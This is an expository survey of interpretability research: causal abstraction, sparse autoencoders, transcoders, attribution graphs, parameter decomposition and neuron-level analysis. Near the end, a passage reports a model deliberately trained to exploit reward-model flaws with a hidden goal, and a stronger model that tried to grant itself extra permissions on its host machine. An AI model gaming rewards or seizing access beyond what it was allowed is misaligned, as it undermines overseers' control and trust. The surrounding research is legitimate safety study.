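*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". It reports that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months in a circle, which suggested that a model might instead answer by moving six steps around it.

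The team used DAS to look for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number to add gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the rate for swapping the answer reached 100%. This is strong evidence that the model combines the two inputs in that MLP. The circle did not appear at the same position in the text until layers 22 to 25.

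They then copied the result of a months question into plain sums such as "a+b=". If the model had computed 6 + 8 for the months question, it should now output 14. It output the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100 in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month. For questions the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In these cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, which the wrong answers alone could not have shown.

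The match is far from complete. Copying in the other direction, from sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours, worked at least 40% of the time on each task, which is still well above chance because the model could have output many different words.

Other researchers are applying the method to less mathematical behaviour. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses DAS and IIA to study how language models keep track of pronouns. These studies mostly concern narrow tasks and models much smaller than today's strongest.

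### Partial matches

Geiger and colleagues consider perfect matches unlikely in networks that have learned complicated tasks. Their theory therefore includes approximate abstraction, which measures how far a simpler model is from a perfect match. Researchers choose a measure of distance between the two models' results, a set of interventions with a probability for each, and a way to combine the distances into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the special case that scores agreement on the output as 1 and disagreement as 0, then averages the scores.

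These choices can make a large difference. Suppose a detailed model adds any two whole numbers, while a simpler one rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 17 and 15, the detailed model gives 32, which rounds down to 30, but the simpler model gives 10 + 10 = 20. An error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is therefore 4.5 and the worst is 10. An average may be good enough for many purposes, but Geiger and colleagues note that safety may require a perfect match on some kinds of input.

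An average also hides where a description fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) addressed this by sorting inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps work. In one test, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swap test in both directions. The sorting showed that the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but badly for the six in between. When the team limited the hypothesis to the four positions where it worked well, IIA rose to 90%.

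In a second, less successful test, the team tried to separate the language spoken in a city from its country, continent and time zone inside Llama-3.1-8B. IIA was only 14.3%. It was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, but these scores are weaker evidence because copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing. The search had probably not found a general variable for language.

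*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out another limitation of IIA, which is that it compares only final outputs and ignores the simpler model's variables and their connections. In the equality task, a swap that flipped X2 instead of X1 would lead to the same output and count as a success.

### Explanations at several levels

If a causal model H₁ correctly summarises a network and another causal model H₂ correctly summarises H₁, then H₂ also correctly summarises the network. People can therefore stack causal models into a hierarchy and use whichever level suits their question.

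Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping any that are out of order. Starting from (3, 2, 1), the first pass gives (2, 1, 3) and the second gives (1, 2, 3). Three models with different levels of detail are all true of this process. The most detailed has a variable for every comparison, a simpler one records only the list after each pass, and the simplest records only the original list and the sorted one.

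Researchers can move up a level by ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, or merging several values of one variable. For example, ignoring the check on the upper limit turns one of the two successful models of Alpaca into the other.

The most detailed explanation is not always the best one. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that it pecked at a target because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

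Li and colleagues used failed swaps to build such an explanation from the top down. They trained a small language model to judge whether "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" is true, where each o is a simple statement about the input. DAS found a place that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. Swaps there worked mainly on inputs where o₁ and o₂ were not both true. On those inputs the answer is the same as o₃, so the place held o₃ rather than the final answer. The team then added a variable for "o₁ and o₂" and repeated the procedure, which split that variable into o₁ and o₂. This also showed that the model was not using the equivalent formula "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)".

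Stacking abstractions works less well when the matches are imperfect, because errors can add up. If one abstraction is right on 90% of interventions and the next is right on 90% of the corresponding ones, the two together are guaranteed to be right on only 80%.

### Activation patching and causal mediation

Several groups developed similar experiments under other names. Language model researchers often use "activation patching" to mean copying activations from one run into another. Geiger and colleagues propose treating the term as a synonym for "interchange intervention", though some authors also use it for deleting activations or replacing them with an average.

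Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures how much of an effect passes through one part of a system. Suppose a network's score for "true" rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when the input changes from x to x′, a total effect of 0.8. Researchers run x′ again, but give one group of neurons the activations they had on x. If the score falls to 0.3, the indirect effect through that group is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A causal model in which the input affects the output only through that group predicts an indirect effect equal to the total, 0.8. Mediation analysis therefore tests a causal abstraction with just three variables (the input, the group of neurons and the output). Jesse Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of a transformer. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that activation patching follows the same logic.

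The framework also covers causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. Researchers use the simpler model only to choose these inputs and never intervene on it.

A shared language makes these methods easier to compare, but fitting a method into the framework is not evidence that its explanations are good. A causal model with only an input and an output is a correct abstraction of any network, yet it explains nothing about what happens in between. Zhang objects that the theory is incomplete and mostly formalises existing methods. This seems a fair criticism of the general theory, but less so of DAS, which found matches that earlier methods had missed. The harder limitation is that researchers must think of a good simpler model before they can test it. Li and colleagues'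 sorting method can suggest missing variables, but even it needs researchers to specify a task and a first hypothesis.

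## The view that behaviour is explained by learned features and circuits

Many interpretability researchers first look for the parts a network computes with and then work out how those parts produce its behaviour, much as biologists study an organism. They think people should not have to guess a causal model before testing it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach in detail, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

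Neurons are the obvious components, and they worked fairly well in the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1. In language models, however, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out that a neuron-by-neuron description would be perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and would not reflect the network's deeper structure.

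### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two neurons. It cannot give each feature its own neuron, but it can give each one a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

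The network stores an input as two numbers by adding up the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Features present | Stored activations | Totals for A, B, C | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
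| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is present, the model recovers it perfectly. If two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only about 0.7% of inputs.

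The first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so it responds to all three features and looks polysemantic. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions that interfere much less than these three.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that small networks trained to reproduce rare features learn to represent them in superposition. Their result does not show that superposition is the reason large language models are hard to interpret, and some researchers now argue that it is not.

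### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that converts a layer's activations h into a long list of feature activations f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text, record its activations, and train the SAE to minimise

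‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first part measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers keep the columns of W₂ at length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

The penalty favours the right directions. In the example above, the network stores B as (−0.5, 0.87). An SAE with directions along the axes would need activations of 0.5 and 0.87 to describe this point, a total of 1.37, while an SAE that had learned B's direction would need a single activation of 1.

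Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. These labels can be wrong even when they look obvious. Ameisen and colleagues studied features for adding two numbers below 100, where they could check every feature on all 10,000 possible sums. They found that one feature detected the addition of a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, though from text examples alone they had taken it to represent sums ending in 5.

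An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how the network computes the next ones. A transcoder has the same form but takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its training minimises

‖MLP(h′) − ŷ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where ŷ is the prediction. Researchers can then take out the MLP and put the transcoder in its place. This makes it much easier to trace how one feature affects a later one, because the effect no longer passes through a layer of polysemantic neurons.

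### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic used transcoders to trace how its models produce particular answers. Ameisen and colleagues built a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but it would hide any real interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features across those layers.

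Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives what the team calls a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model gave the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, about 235 of them active at each token.

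Since a 50% match is too low for the replacement to stand in for the original, the team corrects the replacement separately for each prompt. They add "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the agreement is not evidence for the explanation.

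An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and their effects on each other as arrows. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by a weight. For example, if a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the arrow between them has a strength of 0.6. A feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of the arrows that lead to it. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so researchers remove the weakest parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

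Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly added "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state and then its capital. In the attribution graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also had direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well.

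The team tested this on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital were largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

The most convincing test used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find features for California. When the team suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention, although the researchers adjusted how strongly to activate the new features instead of copying activations directly from the Oakland prompt. The result is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step that represents the state.

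Less expectedly, Lindsey and colleagues found what they call planning when the model wrote rhyming poems. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" at the line break changed the probability of the last word, but doing the same at other positions had no effect. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

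### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and the published examples come from the successes. They say that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention causes many of the failures. For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by finding the word that followed the previous "Aunt". The graph omits this step and shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, because the method fixes the attention patterns. Similarly, the graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War.

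Error nodes can also hide the cause of a behaviour. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model sometimes answers because something has switched off a feature for declining to answer.

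Many features are narrower than the concepts people want to find, a problem called feature splitting. One team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced even more specific features. Some researchers are trying to solve this problem with sparse autoencoders that arrange features in a hierarchy.

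The team also changed activations in the corrected replacement and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore better treated as a source of hypotheses, and the California swap is stronger evidence than the graph that suggested it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lets other researchers try this on openly available models.

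### The objection that activations reflect the data

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Apollo Research, makes a more basic objection. Activations depend on the data as well as on the network's computation. A method that analyses only one layer's activations may therefore find patterns that the network never uses.

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and processes them independently. If every example in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve, the activations will reflect that curve. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could then divide the curve into hundreds of segments and assign a feature to each, even though the network has not learned the curve.

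An SAE may also divide real information in the wrong way. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will learn "red square", "blue square" and so on, because it then needs only one active feature per object instead of two. Similarly, in the earlier example, an SAE with a fourth direction for the combination of A and B can describe the activations with one feature when both occur, which halves the penalty.

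The essay's last example is an MLP with ten neurons that together approximate x². Later layers use only one weighted sum of the ten activations. The activations alone are not enough to identify this sum, because the weights that come after them determine it.

One reply in the discussion below the essay was that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. This would show that the network does not use the curve. Defenders of the essay answered that a direction close to the right one would also affect the output, and that nobody knows exactly what effect the true feature should have.

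Another reply was that "red square" is a useful description even if the network handles the colour and the shape separately, since it tells people which concepts are present. The counterargument was that neurons also contain all the information, divided differently, and that finding the right division is the whole task. The essay's defenders conceded that they had no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may be". They also accepted that ordinary transcoders have similar problems. For example, a transcoder can still learn the segments when an MLP only rotates the points on the curve.

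The objection seems right about features that researchers have labelled but not tested, especially as SAEs can produce plausible features even from networks with random weights. It is weaker against the Texas features, because swapping them changed the answer in the predicted way. But the network could still be using a variable that is broader or narrower than "Texas".

### Practical uses of SAEs

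SAEs have often disappointed in practice. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an overview of interpretability methods, different teams found different features in the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God", for example, might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. On practical tasks such as lie detection, SAEs generally did no better than simpler methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, note that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving SAE research lower priority. They blame the field's lack of results on a flawed founding assumption.

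A simple probe can beat an SAE at detection. This is unsurprising, because researchers train the probe on labelled examples of what they want to detect, and it can use any direction in the activations. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations in general, and whatever it fails to reconstruct is lost. SAEs and transcoders should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because their training needs no labels.

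One experiment partly supports this view. Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model started adding such verses without being trained directly to do so. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active on all 100 short prompts they tried in a chat format, but on only one of the same prompts without that format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the team already knew that the model had a hidden goal, which made the features easier to recognise.

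Anthropic has since used an SAE to investigate a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes tried to give itself extra permissions on the computer it was running on. According to Astral Codex Ten, the researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. When they suppressed the features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to avoid risky actions. The labels seem to have been right but were misleading about what the features did.

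Some companies use SAE features in products. The interpretability company Goodfire announced in October 2025 that it had deployed probes based on these features at Rakuten to detect personal data. Other researchers now use transcoders as a standard tool. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin, 2026) studies how features group together in Google's Gemma 3 models, using 16,384 ready-made transcoder features per MLP layer as its units.

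According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers have given up hope of finding a single best technique and now combine several. One technique is to train a second language model to describe the first model's activations in plain English. The descriptions can reveal a lot about what the first model represents, but they come from another opaque network and do not explain the first model's computation.

### Splitting the weights

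Parameter decomposition answers the objection about activations more directly, since it splits up the network's weights. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input.

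Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single component could contain all of these weights. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs that require the fact.

The three-feature network shows how this works. Its weights form a table whose columns are the directions of A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
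|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The table splits into three components, each with one of these columns and zeros elsewhere. If only A is present, the network needs only A's component, because shrinking the other two by any amount leaves the totals for B and C between −0.5 and 0, which the network turns into zero. Braun and colleagues' method recovered components like these from a small trained network.

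The method was impractical for larger networks because every component took up as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also had to decide in advance how many components should be active, and the method relied on rough estimates of each component's importance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with much smaller pieces. They write each table of weights as

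W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each piece measures how much of the direction v is in the input and adds that much of the direction u to the output. A small extra network predicts how important each piece is on the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece stays as it is. If g is 0, the method may shrink it by any amount. Training penalises changes in the network's output and also penalises high values of g, so a piece should get a high value only if the network really needs it.

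Researchers need to be able to remove the unimportant components in any combination, not just all at once. Otherwise they could invent a separate component to give the right output for each training example. These components would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly on those examples without explaining how the network works.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made this test stricter by also searching for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. When they allowed the method between half and four times the usual number of pieces, it still used only 6,500 to 7,000 by a stricter count, whereas the number of features in transcoders rose roughly in line with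 their capacity. This is good evidence that the method avoids feature splitting, at least in a small model.

The method also works on attention, which Anthropic's graphs leave unexplained. An attention module has several units, called heads, that work in parallel. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pieces that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing one of the two greatly reduced this attention, while removing most of the other pieces they tested had very little effect.

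The decomposition is still far from exact. When the model used only the pieces marked as needed, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The search for damaging removals also showed that removing certain combinations of pieces marked as unimportant can completely change the output. The difference from the original output, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. The team argues that perfect resistance to such searches is not necessarily desirable, because a search can exploit random noise in parts the network is barely using, but it expects that much better results are possible.

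In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That seems optimistic, since the largest model it has fully decomposed is tiny by current standards. The explanations are also incomplete. The method identifies which pieces of the weights the model needs, but Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how those pieces interact inside the MLP neurons.

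## The view that individual neurons are already readable

Decomposing a network's activations or weights is worthwhile only if its neurons are too tangled to study directly. Most interpretability researchers have thought for years that they are. Anthropic (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". One of its examples was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

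In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who helped find the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and now works at Goodfire, blames weak tools and fixable faults in the design of early networks. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and several teams have since tested parts of it.

### A second look at InceptionV1

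According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common. If so, it detects a single feature, and it seemed to detect two because researchers sorted the images that activated it by the objects in them. Researchers can check this the way they checked the curve detectors, by showing the network artificial V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car.

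Cammarata and Chris Olah themselves found another well-known example in 2019, a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, which later neurons could read back out, and this became the original example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the pattern, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

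The third piece of evidence comes from retraining the network. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars. This differs from what we would expect if networks combined unrelated features in the same neuron when they ran short of neurons, because the smallest versions would then have the most mixed neurons.

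The retraining shows that a network of this size can learn these images without a jumbled last layer. It is weaker evidence about other networks, partly because "easily interpretable" is a matter of judgement. An image classifier may also be an easy case, since it sorts pictures into categories people have already named.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to new inputs that resemble the ones it already responds to. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic, although each step was reasonable.

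The idea would be hard to refute if researchers applied it loosely, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Watching neurons during training makes it testable, since the intermediate associations have to appear in the right order. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret. He found that they began responding to things related to what they already responded to, rather than to arbitrary new things.

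Søgaard is still right that a network's origin does not affect how hard its inferences are to understand, but saved copies from different stages of training may help people notice a connection they would otherwise miss.

### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata's best-known figure concerns language models, and it counts "poles", not neurons. In the networks described so far, a neuron's activation was usually zero or positive. Many current language models use gated neurons, whose activations can also be strongly negative. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g (the gate) and u, and its activation is

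a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. With g = −3, the gate is nearly shut, and u = 2 gives about −0.3.

The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is a fixed list of numbers. A positive activation pushes the stream in the direction of w, and a negative one pushes it the opposite way. The two signs can therefore serve different functions, and researchers treat them as the neuron's two poles.

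Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Counting poles is reasonable because later parts of the network can respond differently to positive and negative contributions, but "90% of neurons have one job" would be a stronger claim.

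The figure also depends on how weak an activation researchers still count. One neuron in Cammarata's examples responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. If its activation peaks at 10 and reaches 3 for steam engines, researchers who count only activations above 5 would find that it responds to one subject, but with a cutoff of 2, they would find several related ones.

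Some researchers set the threshold by percentile instead, which can mislead when a neuron responds to something rare. If only one token in 10,000 strongly activates a neuron, the top 3% of its activations include that token and 299 others that do not. Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron by its own natural range.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one job, such as whether to count closely related idioms in two languages together. Their tools also make mistakes. One tool assigned "unrelated jobs" to the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. Cammarata treats all of these percentages as rough indications.

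The view that individual neurons are already readable is still very far from earlier results. In the human ratings for *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The sparse autoencoder's features scored much higher, which helped persuade researchers to give up on neurons. In another 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, an automated method found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

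The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress, because the models, tools and criteria all differed. In a fairer comparison, people would rate neurons and learned features from the same modern model without knowing which were which. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

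The team first measured how many neurons matter at any one time. On each run, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, which raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, for example, the probability the model typically gives the correct next token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%. People can therefore ignore most weak activations, which are also the ones they find hardest to describe. However, a small rise in average loss can still hide serious damage to a particular ability, because most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict.

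Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes". They traced which earlier parts of the network caused each activation and which later parts used it, and put activations with the same role into the same mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

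This is a better criterion than whether the inputs look alike to a person, because causes and effects inside the network do not depend on how anyone labels the inputs. The V shape in InceptionV1 shows how unreliable people's first impressions of similarity can be.

AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them in plain English. The team tested these descriptions in three ways.

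In a detection test, another model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is easy to rule out because it rarely mentions anything close to the neuron's subject. Even a vague description such as "American places" would often be enough to tell passages about Colorado from random ones.

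High accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but it would also wrongly flag 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

In the simulation test, which was harder, the team removed a neuron and then replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from the description alone. This recovered 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that were repairable, the simulation would recover about 0.006. Because the test measures the effect on the model's predictions, it is much closer to an interchange intervention than a label is.

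The descriptions also helped in writing new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so they do more than summarise familiar examples. However, quite different inputs might also activate the same neurons.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results depend on. One reason for studying a network's internals is to anticipate how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail when they would be most useful. The post proposes testing them on gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a simple standard, which is that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. Detection against random text does not meet that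 standard, since someone who reads a passage about Colorado already knows its subject.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers at Stanford and the non-profit AI research organisation Transluce had already used neurons to explain particular behaviours. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent".

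They scored each neuron by comparing the two versions of a sentence:

score = (change in the neuron's activation) × (effect of a small change in that activation on the preference for the correct verb)

If a neuron's activation rises by 2 when "parent" becomes "parents", and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the preference for "are", the neuron's score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The team built a circuit from the neurons with the highest scores, then tested it in the original model by holding every other neuron at its average activation.

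They report two numbers. Let m be the strength of the model's preference for the correct verb:

faithfulness score = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m for the whole model − m with nothing working)

The completeness score uses the same formula, but with the circuit switched off and everything else working. It measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit, so lower is better. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Suppose m is 4.0 for the whole model and 0 with everything switched off. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the rest of the model gives 0.2, the faithfulness score is 0.95 and the completeness score is 0.05.

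About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. This neuron circuit was about as compact as one built from SAE features.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE features, partly because researchers had used the numbers in an MLP's output instead of the neurons in its hidden layer. Circuits built from the output numbers were about 100 times larger. The likely reason is that the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, which favours distinct roles for individual neurons. The output numbers aren't processed separately in this way, and one neuron's contribution can spread over all of them. A better scoring method closed the remaining gap.

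Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's experiment in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as identifying the state a city is in, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues obtained a very similar result with a specially trained transcoder.

Neurons have the advantage of being the network's own parts, so researchers do not have to train a second network to find them or add error nodes for whatever that second network fails to reproduce. But the agreement task used only four simple sentence patterns, so it is a better test of whether neurons can match SAE features than of how much of a model's behaviour either can explain.

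### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have the same effect each time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention the name.

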